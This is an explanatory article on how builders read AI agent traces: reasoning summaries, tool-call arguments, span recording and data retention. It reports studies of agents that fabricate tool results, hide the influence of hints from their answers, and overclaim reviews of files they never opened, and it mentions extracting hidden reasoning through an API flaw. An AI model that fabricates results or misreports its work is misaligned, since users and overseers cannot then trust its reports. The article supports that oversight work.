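A trace may also contain no reasoning text, whether or not the model reasoned. Claude can skip thinking on a simple request, and on models that let a developer force a tool call, the forced call comes with no thinking block. In both cases there is no reasoning to show. But if the block is present with an empty text field, the model did reason and the API left the text out. Google warns that summaries can be missing when the request was simple, when the developer has switched them off, or when the thought was an image.

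With OpenAI's older o3 models, reasoning summaries were least reliable for agents. According to one reply in a thread on the company's developer forum, *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, OpenAI's internal position was that missing summaries were "known and expected" under some conditions, particularly when the request included tools. OpenAI had improved the process for GPT-5 and planned to do the same for o3, according to the same reply.

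The token count can show whether the model produced any reasoning to summarise. OpenAI and Google both report how many tokens the model used for reasoning, because customers pay for them. In one example from OpenAI, reasoning took up 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens. If a count like that appears beside an empty panel, the model reasoned at some length but the trace contains none of that reasoning.

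Recent Claude models can also write progress updates between tool calls, which are short notes on what the model has just found and what it will do next. Anthropic says these notes are written for the person watching the agent and are not reasoning. If the developer has asked for summaries, though, the notes arrive in the same type of block as the reasoning, and there is no way to tell them apart. A line such as "The order is in transit, so I'll check the delivery date" could be a summary of the model's reasoning or a status report for the user.

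The models write a progress update before a tool call, so the update could influence that call, but the builder receives only a summary. The models also write fewer updates at higher effort settings and in long chains of tool calls, when a builder would probably want them most.

### What a summary leaves out

In symbols, a summariser turns the chain of thought $z$ into a summary $s$, while the agent's model chooses the action $a$ using $z$:

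$$s \sim q(s \mid z), \qquad a \sim p(a \mid c, z).$$

The summary doesn't appear in the second expression. Anthropic confirms this for Claude, where a different model writes the summary and the thinking model never receives it. The API can stream the summary while Claude is still working, so a builder may read it seconds before the tool call appears, but it can't have influenced the call. The summary helps explain the action only if it matches the chain of thought and the chain of thought reflects what led to the action.

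Suppose the model reasoned, "4417 might be an invoice number. Invoices here seem to have five digits, so it's probably an order." The summary might read, "The customer provided order number 4417, so I'll look it up." If 4417 later turned out to be an invoice, the raw text would show that the model had considered this and dismissed it for a bad reason, but someone who read only the summary would think the model had never had any doubt.

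*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) warns that a summary may drop hedges, changes of direction and self-corrections that a reader would need to judge the model's confidence. The summary may also make the reasoning look more coherent than it was, or add unsupported claims. The paper's experiments don't test this, because they cover open-weight models and their internal activations. It leaves the effect of providers' summaries to future work.

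In *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) used a security flaw to recover hidden reasoning from models made by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They found the recovered text more detailed than the companies' summaries. They had no originals to check it against, but on 120 programming problems its length was usually close to the number of reasoning tokens the companies reported. They compared the recovered text with the summaries mainly to confirm that the recovery had worked. The comparison supports the view that summaries lose detail, but it doesn't establish how often they lose the detail that explains an action.

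Experiments on open-weight models give better figures for what a reader misses by seeing only the final answer. Researchers give a model a question with a misleading hint, then check whether it acknowledges the hint's influence in its thinking and in its answer. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), when the thinking acknowledged the hint, 55.4% of answers did not. The answer alone acknowledged the hint in just 0.5% of cases. *Lie to Me* (2026) found an extreme case in GPT-OSS-120B, one of OpenAI's open-weight models, which acknowledged hints in 93.0% of its thinking texts and none of its answers. The paper used keyword matching for this comparison and treats the rates as approximate.

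These numbers are relevant to a builder whose trace shows no reasoning, who can look for such an admission only in the answer. They don't show how a summary would compare. Depending on how good it is, a summariser might keep every mention of a hint or leave it out as a passing remark. Anthropic says its summaries preserve the key ideas, but gives no measurements.

Outside researchers can't easily fill this gap. They could summarise an open-weight model's reasoning themselves and count what goes missing, but this would test their own summariser, not Anthropic's or OpenAI's. Davies and Bearman recommend that developers give qualified third parties access to the raw text, partly because outsiders can't otherwise reproduce a developer's measurements of it.

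The raw text would not always be more useful to a builder than a summary. A single response from an OpenAI model can involve tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, and few people would read all of them to find one mistake. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) notes that readers can struggle to find an error even when the reasoning trace is accurate. A summary is a reasonable place to start, as long as the builder doesn't conclude that the model had no doubts or alternatives because the summary mentions none.

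### Explanations written after the action

Besides its chain-of-thought view, Copilot Studio has a Rationale feature, which explains why the agent called a particular tool or how it filled in the tool's inputs. AI generates this explanation only when the builder selects "Show rationale". According to Microsoft, it is based on "agent metadata and activity", meaning the agent's configuration and the record of what it did. Microsoft warns that the explanation might be inaccurate and tells builders to use their own judgement.

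The warning is justified because the explanation is written after the action has been recorded. Suppose a builder asks why the agent called Look Up Order. A model given the request and the tool's description can easily answer that the customer wanted an order's status and that this tool retrieves it. It could write the same answer if the agent had picked the tool only because it came first in the list, as GPT-4.1 usually did when Faghih and colleagues gave it identical tools. A rationale based on the tools' descriptions could not explain that preference. Microsoft doesn't specify whether the recorded activity includes the model's chain of thought. If it does, the rationale could draw on that too.

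An on-demand rationale can still be useful as a guess. If the rationale is that the agent chose a tool because its description contains the phrase "order status", the builder can remove the phrase, rerun the request and see whether the choice changes. Copilot Studio offers rationales only for certain kinds of completed steps, so builders can't get one for a failed call.

Another way to get an explanation afterwards is to ask the agent itself, as Salesforce's 2024 article on Atlas describes. Whether the agent has access to its earlier reasoning depends on the model. In OpenAI's example of a multi-step conversation, the input and output carry over from one step to the next, but the reasoning tokens do not. A model without those tokens has to infer its reasons from the conversation, much as a separate explainer would. Recent Claude models keep earlier reasoning in their input by default, so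 their explanations could draw on it, but may not.

### Whether asking for reasons reduces hallucinations

In the same article, Salesforce gave builders a second reason to want this text. It claimed, without offering data, that prompting a model to share its thoughts, or its reasons for selecting an action, "prevents hallucinations tremendously". A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. In the order example, the agent might invent an order number for the lookup or promise a delivery date that no tool had returned.

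The claim is plausible if the model writes its reasons before acting. A model that first writes "the customer has not given an order number" is probably less likely to make one up in the next line. But an explanation the builder requests afterwards can't undo a hallucination in a call the agent has already made.

Published tests of related claims show small or mixed effects. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) compared document summaries by people with summaries by five models. The human summary won 68% of the comparisons on factual accuracy. When the models were instructed to list the document's three to five most important claims, with evidence for each, before writing, the human win rate fell to 65%. Since 50% would mean that people and models were equally accurate, listing the claims and evidence closed about a sixth of the gap.

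*Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization* (2025) found that reasoning helped only in some set-ups. GPT-5, which reasons internally, scored best on two automatic measures of factual consistency, which favours reasoning in general. Prompts that asked for explicit reasoning steps did worse. They mostly produced summaries closer to the human-written reference, but across all methods, closeness to the reference was negatively correlated with factual consistency (−0.685).

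More reasoning can even increase hallucinations. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025), researchers told Gemini 2.5 Flash to answer factual questions only when it was sure. On one question, with a limit of 256 thinking tokens, the model ran out of room and declined to answer. With a higher limit, it finished its reasoning, became confident and gave a wrong answer. The researchers inferred this explanation from Google's thought summaries, so it depends on those summaries being accurate.

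None of these experiments involved an agent choosing an action, so they don't refute Salesforce's claim, but they give no reason to expect a tremendous effect. Salesforce could test the claim directly by running the same requests with and without the instruction to give reasons, and counting how often the agent calls a tool with a value that isn't in its input.

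## How an API call is filled in, run and used in the answer

After the agent picks an action, the model fills in the action's inputs. In the order trace, it copied the order number from the customer's message. The planner then runs the call, and the model turns the result into an answer. Any of these steps can go wrong without an error message, so a builder has to compare each step's input with its output.

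### From "Texas" to "TX"

The planner puts the action's schema in the model's input along with the request. The schema gives each input a name, a type, such as text or number, and usually a description. The model may copy a value from the user's message, take it from an earlier result, or rewrite it to fit the schema.

In Microsoft's training lab *Orchestration with Copilot Studio*, an agent rewrites part of a user's question to fill in a tool's input. The agent searches a company's customer accounts with a tool called Find Account, which has an input called `search`. When the user types "What are the accounts in Texas?", the trace's Inputs panel shows `"search": "TX"`. Microsoft attributes the change to the input's description, which specifies a "two digit state code in all caps" (meaning two letters). According to Microsoft, the database search matches only that form, so a search for "Texas"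 would have returned nothing.

The trace records both the user's word and the value the tool received, so it shows the conversion but not its cause. The description is the obvious candidate, but language models can also produce state codes without instructions, so this one might have written "TX" anyway. A builder could test this by deleting the phrase from the description and repeating the request in several new conversations.

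Suppose the description said only "the place to search for". The model might write "Texas", get an empty list and tell the user that there are no accounts in Texas. That answer agrees with the tool result but is false. A builder who saw only the answer would suspect missing data, but the trace would show that the tool had searched for the wrong word.

Microsoft says vague input descriptions are the most common reason for a wrong argument, but gives no figures. Even with good descriptions, a model writes the value, so it can vary between runs, and Microsoft goes too far in saying that such descriptions make the conversion of data between steps "deterministic". To avoid relying on the model for this, the builder can add code so that the tool accepts both "Texas" and "TX". Strict descriptions can also cause errors. The `search` input takes account names as well as state codes, so the model might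 turn a search for a company called Texas Star Bakery into "TX Star Bakery".

Other platforms have the same problem. Cognite, which sells software for industrial data, tells builders to check that a request for high-priority work orders produced the filter `priority = 1` and not the text "HIGH". Salesforce describes an agent that has a contact's name when the workflow needs the contact's ID. Salesforce's own administrators had trouble with the word "my", for which the agent's simplest reading was "records I own". The team often meant content they had contributed to, so they added an instruction explaining this. In all these cases the trace shows the value, but the builder has to know which value the tool requires.

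A value may also come from several lines earlier in the trace. In the Microsoft lab, the user follows the Texas question with "What are all the details on them?" The agent takes the four accounts from the previous result and calls a second tool once for each, using that account's identifier. If a builder can't find a value in the request, the instructions or the earlier results, the model may have made it up.

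### Checking and running the call

Before running a call, the planner can compare it with the schemas. Let $A$ be the set of actions the agent has, $S_a$ the input names that action $a$ accepts, and $R_a$ the ones it requires. A call to $a$ with inputs named $N$ passes if

$$a \in A \quad \text{and} \quad R_a \subseteq N \subseteq S_a,$$

and if each value has the right type. Iyer (2026), in *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents*, tested a check of this kind. Across ten hosted models, Iyer counted 322 cases of tool hallucination, which includes calls to tools that don't exist and inputs that no schema declares. Calls to made-up tools were concentrated in the set-up where the models wrote their calls as unconstrained JSON.

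A schema check can't catch a wrong value that fits the schema. "Texas" and "TX" are both text, so both would pass. The planner could reject "Texas" only if the schema listed the permitted codes, which would be awkward for a field that also takes account names.

A missing permission may leave no failed call in the trace. Salesforce says that if a builder has added an action to a topic but Plan Tracer doesn't list it under that topic, the cause is almost certainly permissions. An agent in Salesforce has access rights like any other user, and the builder should check these rights before rewriting any descriptions.

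The model can also write a call that never runs. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) examined runs with wrong answers from 13 models. In 469 of the runs by proprietary models, the trace recorded no tool call, and in 462 of those the model had written an action and a final answer in the same output. The software read the final answer first and stopped, so the action never ran, and the answer gave the result the model had predicted. This failure appears in a trace as an answer that reports a tool result not recorded above it.

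Fabricated tool use ranged from 0% of the wrong runs for GPT-4o to 42.5% for Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model. These rates partly reflect the software. Another model, Qwen2.5-14B, called a tool in 61% of runs with this software and in 93.5% with its built-in format for tool calls. *LiveMCPBench* (2025) found some form of tool-use hallucination in 9% of 814 tool calls by Claude Sonnet 4, a strong model at the time.

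### When the result is unusable

An empty result can mean that there is nothing to find or that the agent looked in the wrong place. Cognite warns that filtering on a nonexistent property can also return nothing. Some agents repeat the same call after an empty result, and Cognite recommends instructing them instead to report that they found nothing.

A result can also be correct but poorly labelled. A Salesforce employee put an account's record ID into a prompt template without labelling it, and the model reported it as the account's passport number. Adding the words "Account record Id" fixed the problem. The same could happen with a tool that returns a bare number in a field called `value`.

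In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) tested how Gemini 2.5 Flash responds when every tool call returns an unusable result. They asked it for facts that only a tool could provide, such as the balance of a fictional bank account. They counted a response as dishonest if it gave a value without a warning or declined for a false reason, such as claiming that the agent cannot access balances. Across 688 questions, 14.1% of responses were dishonest, but the rate depended heavily on what the tool returned.

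| What the tool returned | Reported status | Dishonest responses |
|---|---|---|
| Server error or timeout | error | 0.0% |
| Text cut off before the value | ok | 3.5% |
| Empty result | ok | 8.1% |
| Data without the needed field | ok | 14.0% |
| Outdated or expired data | ok | 18.6% |
| Corrupted value | ok | 23.3% |
| `[REDACTED]` in place of the value | ok | 45.3% |

The highest rate may overstate the problem, because it counts answers that repeat the placeholder, such as "The balance is [REDACTED]", together with answers that invent a balance, such as $4,182.30. A customer would probably notice that something was wrong with the first kind, but the second would be much harder to spot.

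Given the zero in the first row, a simple repair might be to have the tool check its own output and report an error when the value is missing. Sethi and colleagues propose this but didn't test it. They did test adding a prompt instruction that makes the model write `retrieval_status: OK` or `retrieval_status: FAILED` before it answers. This cut dishonest responses from 14.1% to 0.87%, while adding an instruction to verify the result, without the status line, cut them only to 6.5%. Builders can also search the trace for the status line. More than 99% of answers were honest when the model wrote FAILED, while nearly half were fabrications when it left the line out.

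Every result in the benchmark was unusable, so the test can't measure how often the extra line would make a model reject a usable one. Gemini 2.5 Flash is also an old model now. A larger model from the same family graded the responses, and the researchers checked its grades against one person's labels for 30 of them. But grading mistakes are unlikely to explain such a large difference between errors and false "ok" messages.

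### What a claim in the answer rests on

Even when a call returns a good result, the model may have to work out the answer from it. Later in the Microsoft lab, the user asks how old a contact is. No tool returns an age, so the agent retrieves a birthdate of 22 April 1960 and calculates that the contact is 66 on 10 May 2026. The answer is correct, but a program that checked for a source by searching the tool results for "66" would find nothing.

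A better check has to follow the link from the birthdate to the age. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of 71 works, propose a vocabulary for such links. They describe a run as a graph, which they call its execution provenance. Some nodes are pieces of content, such as requests, tool inputs, results and claims. Others are events, such as tool calls and reasoning steps. Nine types of link connect the nodes, and four of them are enough for most questions about tool results:

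- A step *uses* a piece of content if the software supplied it to that step.
- A step *depends on* something if the step would have gone differently without it.
- One piece of content *derives* from another if it is a copy, summary or other transformation of it.
- A piece of content *supports* a claim if someone who accepted the content would have good enough grounds to accept the claim.

Evidence tracing uses only the part of this graph that connects claims to their evidence. It keeps the links for support, derivation, contradiction and invalidation, and drops the links that record how the run unfolded.

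Suppose the shop's agent has a second action, Track Parcel, and a customer asks when order 4417 will arrive. This time Look Up Order returns a tracking number, TR-88, but no date. The agent passes TR-88 to Track Parcel, which returns the order number and an expected delivery date of 12 October. The agent answers, "Order 4417 should arrive on Monday, 12 October." The main path through the graph is

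```
Look Up Order → first result → "TR-88" → Track Parcel → second result → answer
```

and its most important links are these:

| From | Link | To | How to establish it | In the evidence view? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look Up Order | generates | First result | Read the log | No |
| "TR-88" | derives from | First result | Compare the contents | Yes |
| Track Parcel | uses | "TR-88" | Read the log | No |
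| Track Parcel | depends on | "TR-88" | Change it and rerun | No |
| Track Parcel | generates | Second result | Read the log | No |
| Answering step | uses | Both results | Read the log | No |
| Second result | supports | Answer | Judge the contents | Yes |

The first result was essential to this run because it gave the agent the tracking number. But it contains no date, so it doesn't support the answer. An investigator needs the full graph to find out why the agent tracked this parcel, but only the evidence view to check the date. In that view, Wang and colleagues would mark the first result as a "support candidate", meaning that its content could have reached the answer but nobody has yet judged whether it supports the answer.

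More detailed logging would fill in only part of the table. The software can record which content it gave to which step, but establishing dependence requires changing something and rerunning the agent. To establish whether one text supports another, a person or a model has to read both and judge, ideally against a standard chosen in advance. The same judgment is needed for citations, which Cognite adds to every answer so that users can check the underlying records. A cited record may be on the right subject and still not support the claim.

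### Removing or altering a result

A result's presence in the trace proves that the model received it, but not that the model used it. In the parcel example, the date almost certainly came from the second result, because the model had no other source for it. It's harder to tell whether the model used a result when it could have known the answer already. If an agent searches for the capital of Australia and answers "Canberra", the answer will match the search result whether or not the model used it.

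One way to test whether the model used a result is to remove it and let the model continue from the same point. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) does this with document-search agents. It deletes one of the ten documents a search returned, keeps everything before that step unchanged, and attributes any later difference to the deletion. This attribution is valid only if an unchanged replay would reproduce the original run. Where the model's output varies, the builder should repeat both versions several times, as with an edited topic description. Removal can also miss a real influence. If two results both contain the delivery date, deleting only one may leave the answer unchanged.

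Altering the result is often more informative. The builder can make a test copy of Track Parcel that returns 15 October instead of 12 October, and see which date the agent gives. Let $c$ be everything else in the model's input, $o$ the original result, $o'$ the altered one, and $d$ the original claim. The effect of the result on the claim is

$$\Delta = \Pr(d \mid c, o) - \Pr(d \mid c, o').$$

If the agent gives 12 October in all 20 runs with the original result and in none with the altered one, the estimate of $\Delta$ is 1 and the date clearly came from the tool. If it answers "Canberra" just as often when the search result is changed to "Sydney", the estimate is 0. The model may have ignored the result or rejected it as wrong, so the altered value should be plausible.

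*The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (2026) makes a similar comparison for models that use tools to inspect images. It swaps the returned image while keeping the call and everything before it fixed, then measures how much the model's probabilities for the possible answers shift. This can detect an influence too weak to change the final answer. But it requires access to those probabilities, and it measures them only before any further reasoning, which might change them.

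These tests work best on the output directly after the change. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) removed a web agent's chosen action from its list of options and reran the agent. One step later, the original and the rerun chose the same action in only 28.1% of pairs, and they were on largely different pages. After that, the steps in the two runs no longer clearly correspond, so comparing them line by line explains little.

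### Results that agents trust too much or ignore

In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models three kinds of tool and replaced the relevant part of each result with something false but fairly plausible. In search results, for example, they replaced the current German chancellor with a former one. In summaries written by a second model, they made one main claim false. In the results of calculations, they scaled each number up or down by a factor of up to two, and in half the problems they also changed its sign.

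| Tool | Answers that repeated the false content | The same, where the model knew the right answer without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Summaries by a second model | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Calculations | 35.5% | 33.5% |

For web search, the first column is partly good news. Agents search because the model's knowledge may be out of date, and an agent that never changed its answer based on the results would be useless. The second column is more worrying, especially for calculations, since those answers don't change over time. Newer and larger models had the same problem, with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 repeating the false search content about half the time on a smaller set of questions.

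Across the search and calculation tests, only 4.2% of the agents' answers with false content included a warning to the user. The reasoning text showed signs of a problem more often. When two Qwen reasoning models passed on a false calculation, their reasoning referred to a conflict in 88% and 96% of cases and contained the correct number in 73% and 64%. A builder could therefore have found the problem by reading the trace, even though the user received the wrong number without a warning.

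Six models repeated false calculations in 40.2% of cases when a tool returned them, but in only 1.8% when the user supplied the same calculations. The two set-ups also differed in which tools the models could call. Instructing the models to verify conflicting results with further tool calls lowered the 40.2% rate to 30.4% and did not reduce accuracy when the tool was right.

Agents also make the opposite mistake of not using a correct result. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026) studied agents that answer chemistry questions by running a simulator, whose reports can exceed 800,000 characters. To save space, many agent systems now write long results to a file and give the model only a short preview or a pointer to the file. Agents given only the preview or pointer computed the correct value about as often as agents given the whole report, but they gave it as their answer less often.

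The study sorts each wrong answer by checking whether the correct value appeared in any tool result the agent received, and whether the agent answered with it. A builder could use the same two checks. If the value never reached the model, the builder should look at the call or how the software shortens results. If the value reached the model but the answer contains something else, the fault lies in the last step.

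Some answers also describe work that the agent did not do. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file completely unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of these runs ended with a misleading report that either claimed a complete review or did not mention the gap. A builder can catch this without rerunning the agent by comparing the required files with those the trace shows it opened.

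## How the steps are recorded and stored

A builder who compares an agent's report with the files it opened assumes that the trace lists all of them. Whether it does depends on which programs keep records, what each record contains and how the records are later combined.

### Sessions, turns, traces and spans

OpenAI's *Tracing*, a guide to the company's dashboard for agents, divides an agent's work into four units. A session holds a whole conversation. A turn is one cycle of work within it, such as everything the agent does to answer the question about order 4417. If the customer then asks to change the delivery address, a second turn begins in the same session. A trace covers one turn, and a span is one recorded step, such as a call to the model or to a tool. Each span has a start time, an end time, a status and any other data the software recorded about the step.

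Other platforms divide the work differently. Salesforce calls a turn an interaction. Microsoft's Copilot Studio groups work into activities, and one activity can cover an entire conversation.

Several programs may write the spans of one trace, so the software stores them as separate records and assembles them later. To make this possible, each span carries its own identifier, its parent's identifier and the identifier of the trace. With invented timings, the order trace might consist of these six spans, all with the same trace identifier:

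| Span | Parent | Recorded step | Starts at | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 01 | none | Agent run | 0 ms | 2,400 ms |
| 02 | 01 | Model call (picks the topic) | 10 ms | 300 ms |
| 03 | 01 | Model call (requests the lookup) | 320 ms | 900 ms |
| 04 | 01 | Look Up Order | 1,230 ms | 150 ms |
| 05 | 04 | Database query | 1,250 ms | 110 ms |
| 06 | 01 | Model call (writes the answer) | 1,390 ms | 1,000 ms |

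To rebuild the tree, a program collects every span with that trace identifier. It places each span under the one whose identifier matches its parent field and sorts spans with the same parent by start time. The span without a parent becomes the root.

```
Agent run
├── Model call (picks the topic)
├── Model call (requests the lookup)
├── Look Up Order
│   └── Database query
└── Model call (writes the answer)
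```

A lost record doesn't always leave a visible gap. If span 04 went missing, a builder could tell, because the parent field of span 05 would match nothing. But the tree would still look complete if span 05 went missing, because no other span lists it as a parent.

### The OpenTelemetry conventions

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that sets common formats for monitoring software. Its protocol, OTLP, defines how programs package and send spans. Its semantic conventions define the names and meanings of the fields inside a span. A group within the project began work on conventions for generative AI in April 2024, according to Greptime's *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools*.

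The conventions give each kind of step an operation name. Four of these names matter most for agents:

| Operation | What the span records | In the order example |
|---|---|---|
| `invoke_agent` | One run of an agent | The whole run |
| `chat` | One call to a model | Each of the three model calls |
| `execute_tool` | One use of a tool | Look Up Order |
| `plan` | A separate planning step | None |

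The `plan` operation appears to be the newest. It isn't on the list in OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, a page from the project's older repository, but Boyu Wang (2026) includes it among the current operations in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, a post for the software company TrueFoundry. A ReAct-style agent plans inside ordinary model calls, so its trace may have no `plan` span. The name would better suit an agent like Einstein Copilot, which wrote a complete plan before acting. Wang also warns that these spans don't expose a model's private reasoning and appear only if the agent's software or a monitoring tool emits them.

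OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* describes a tree with model calls and tool calls side by side under the agent run, as in the order example. The tree therefore doesn't show which model call requested the lookup. A tool call identifier can supply that link, but on the model's side the identifier is part of the output message, which the software may not have recorded. If that message is missing, the builder has to infer the link from the order of the steps.

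Output messages may be missing because the conventions make them optional. By default, software that follows the conventions records facts such as the model's name, the token counts and the durations. It leaves out prompts and tool arguments because they can contain sensitive data. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* makes four fields of a model call opt-in:

- the messages the model received
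- the messages it produced
- its system instructions
- the definitions of its tools

With the default settings, a builder could see that the agent called Look Up Order and that the call took 150 ms. The trace would not contain the customer's question, the number 4417, the delivery date or the answer. In Microsoft's training lab, the builder could not have seen "Texas" become "TX". OpenTelemetry also advises against recording tool definitions by default because they can be large. Leaving them out makes a wrong choice harder to investigate, since Li and colleagues found that small details in those definitions strongly affect which tool a model picks.

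The conventions aren't stable yet. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* gives their status as "Development", and Greptime lists changes for generative AI in each of the five releases from version 1.37 to 1.41. Version 1.37, for example, renamed the field for the model's provider from `gen_ai.system` to `gen_ai.provider.name`, and version 1.41 added a count of reasoning tokens. In June 2026 the project moved the conventions to a separate repository, and the old page is no longer maintained, according to OpenTelemetry's *Moved*. TrueFoundry's Wang found that the new repository still had no official release on 21 August.

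OpenTelemetry asked existing tools not to switch to the new names by default, so a company with two agents may have one that records the provider under the old name and another that records it under the new name. A search for either name would miss the other agent's spans.

### A failed action with a successful lookup

In Scott (2026), in *Agent Platform Tracing*, Salesforce published an Agentforce trace in which the cause of a failure is visible only in the fields of one span. This is the tree with shorter names and without identifiers:

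```
Interaction                              OK     2,430 ms
└── Model step                           OK       167 ms
    └── Topic                            OK         3 ms
        └── Model step                   OK     1,341 ms
            └── Action: Get_Account      ERROR    481 ms
                ├── Run a flow           OK       274 ms
                │   └── Get_Account      OK       266 ms
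                │       └── createrecord OK        42 ms
                └── Model step           OK       884 ms
```

A flow is a stored workflow in Salesforce. The action failed, but the flow it ran and the database step inside that flow both have the status OK. The database step's `db.operation.name` is `query` and its `db.rows_affected` is 0, which means the flow searched for an account and found none. The search has the status OK because it ran without an error, but the action failed because it expected a result.

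The database step is called "Createrecord", but its operation field shows that it only searched. A builder who read only the step names might think the flow had added an account and look for the unwanted record.

The published fields don't include the value that the flow searched for, so a reader can't tell whether the account didn't exist or the agent looked for it under the wrong name, as in the search for "Texas". The status of the whole interaction is OK because the agent carried on after the failure and made another model call. A builder who listed only failed interactions would miss this one, so it's better to search for failed spans, as one of Scott's sample queries does.

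Some steps in this trace lasted longer than the parent steps they are nested under. The last model step took 884 ms, while its parent, the action, took only 481 ms. Higher up, a model step of 1,341 ms sits under a topic span of 3 ms. The nesting therefore probably records which step led to which. OpenTelemetry allows a child span to continue after its parent has ended.

Adding up the durations doesn't work either. The two upper model steps, the topic, the action and the final model step total 2,876 ms, which is 446 ms more than the whole interaction. If the interaction span covers all of them, some must have overlapped. The action may have run during the 1,341 ms model step above it, since the other four add up to 2,395 ms, just under the interaction's total. Salesforce stores the start times, which would show which steps overlapped, but the published tree leaves them out.

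### How Salesforce joins its two sets of records

The trace of the failed lookup comes from a feature called Agent Platform Tracing, which records the work of individual services. A separate feature, Agentforce Session Tracing, records the conversation as the planner handled it.

| | Session Tracing | Agent Platform Tracing |
|---|---|---|
| Level | Planner | Service |
| Records | What the user said, which topic handled it, what the agent replied | Model calls, flows, custom code, timings, errors |
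| Field with the trace identifier | `ssot__TelemetryTraceId__c` | `ssot__TelemetryTrace__c` |

Both features store their records in Data 360, Salesforce's data platform. Suppose a customer complains that the agent couldn't find their account. The builder finds the conversation in the planner-level records, copies the interaction's trace identifier and requests every service-level span with the same identifier. The builder needs both sets of records to check whether the agent searched for the right account, because the customer's words are in the planner-level records and the count of zero search results is in the service-level spans.

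Scott's diagram of the combined records puts spans under the individual steps of an interaction, but the records are joined by an identifier for the whole interaction. If an agent ran the same action twice in one interaction, the join alone wouldn't show which spans belonged to which planner step. The builder would have to compare names and times to match them.

### When an agent delegates work

An agent can also hand part of its task to another agent. OpenAI calls the second agent a subagent, a word Salesforce uses differently, to mean a topic. OpenAI's guide includes a recorded turn in which a root agent started two subagents. One ran a command and the other fetched two documents.

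| Agent | Duration | Model responses | Tool calls | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root agent | 97 s | 6 | 6 | 127,957 |
| Subagent A | 24 s | 2 | 1 | 34,540 |
| Subagent B | 21 s | 3 | 3 | 89,971 |
| Whole turn | 97 s | 11 | 10 | 252,468 |

The trace contains 24 spans: three for agents, 11 for model responses and 10 for tool calls. The durations don't add up to the total for the turn because OpenAI includes the time of child steps in an agent's duration, and because the two subagents' runs overlapped. The token counts do add up, since each agent's count excludes its subagents. The tokens used by the delegation are therefore the sum of the counts for A and B, which is almost half of the total.

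About 99% of the tokens were input. This is normal, because the software counts the conversation so far again for every model response.

Judging by their names, six of the ten tool calls only coordinated the agents: two started subagents, three waited for them and one passed on input. The other four were the command, the two document fetches and a test of a demonstration tool. A reader could easily mistake the total for ten operations on outside systems.

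The trace records each delegation three times. The root agent's model output contains the request, a tool span records the request, and an agent span records the subagent's work. The agent span is directly under the root agent, beside the tool span, so the tree alone doesn't show which request started which subagent. The builder has to look at the contents of the calls to match them.

### What the record can miss

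A service produces spans only if its own code creates them or its operator runs a monitoring tool that does. Some of these tools work without changes to the service's source code. If Look Up Order passes a request to a courier company, the shop's trace may contain one span for the request and nothing about what happened in the courier's system. Salesforce's platform tracing records only work done after an administrator switches it on.

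Tools connected through the Model Context Protocol have often had a related problem. The agent writes one trace and the tool's server writes another, with nothing to link them. Greptime describes a solution in which the agent sends its trace identifier and current span identifier with the call, so that the server can record its own work as a child of that span. Both sides have to support this, so an organization that uses another company's server can't fix the problem alone.

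OpenAI builds a trace only after the turn ends, so a customer may receive an answer before the builder can open the trace. Token counts can arrive even later. A blank count in OpenAI's dashboard means the number is unknown, so a program that treated it as zero would underestimate the cost. An export contains only the traces that exist when the builder requests it, so one requested too early will be incomplete.

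An empty panel can also be misleading because the data may be in another panel. In OpenAI's example, the demonstration tool returned a response, but its result panel is empty because the dashboard stores responses from this type of tool in the call panel.

Busy systems often keep only a sample of their traces to save space. OpenTelemetry lists fields that can help software decide at the start of a span whether to keep it, such as the operation and the model. At that point, the software can't know whether the step will fail. If it keeps 5% of traces at random and a fault affects 20 requests, the probability of keeping at least one faulty trace is

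$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64.$$

The builder would then have about a one in three chance of finding no example of the fault.

Traces also miss activity outside the part of the system they cover. In Copilot Studio, the activity map leaves out any planning by the model within a topic. It also shows builders only their own sessions and those in which the agent used their credentials, so a builder who receives a customer complaint may have to reproduce the problem in a test. Similarly, a tool span can record a command and what it printed, but it can miss files that a script changed or servers it contacted without printing anything.

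Traces can miss time in the same way. In Scott's sample conversation, a user asks Slackbot, the assistant built into Slack, why an interaction took 4 seconds, but the trace covers only 2.69 seconds. Slackbot correctly identifies the slowest recorded step, a model call of 1.01 seconds, but doesn't explain the 1.3-second difference. The user may have overestimated, or the extra time may have passed in the network or in a service without tracing.

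Recording can also stop altogether. An empty dashboard can mean that nothing happened or that the system stopped reporting (OpenTelemetry blog, 2026). One way to tell the difference is to send the agent a harmless test request at regular intervals. If that request doesn't appear in the records, something is wrong with the recording.

### Personal data, access and retention

The recorded text that is most useful to an agent's developers is often the most private. Customers give agents their names, addresses and sometimes their reasons for returning a product, and tool results contain account records. OpenTelemetry warns that recorded messages are likely to contain personal data and that tool arguments and results may contain sensitive information. It allows software to filter or shorten messages before storing them.

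A builder who needs the text can store it in the span, but then anyone with access to the trace can read it. The builder can instead keep the text in separate storage and put only a reference to it in the span. An engineer could then see that a lookup took 40 seconds without being able to read the customer's address. According to Greptime, OpenTelemetry recommends separate storage for production systems with sensitive data or a large volume of records.

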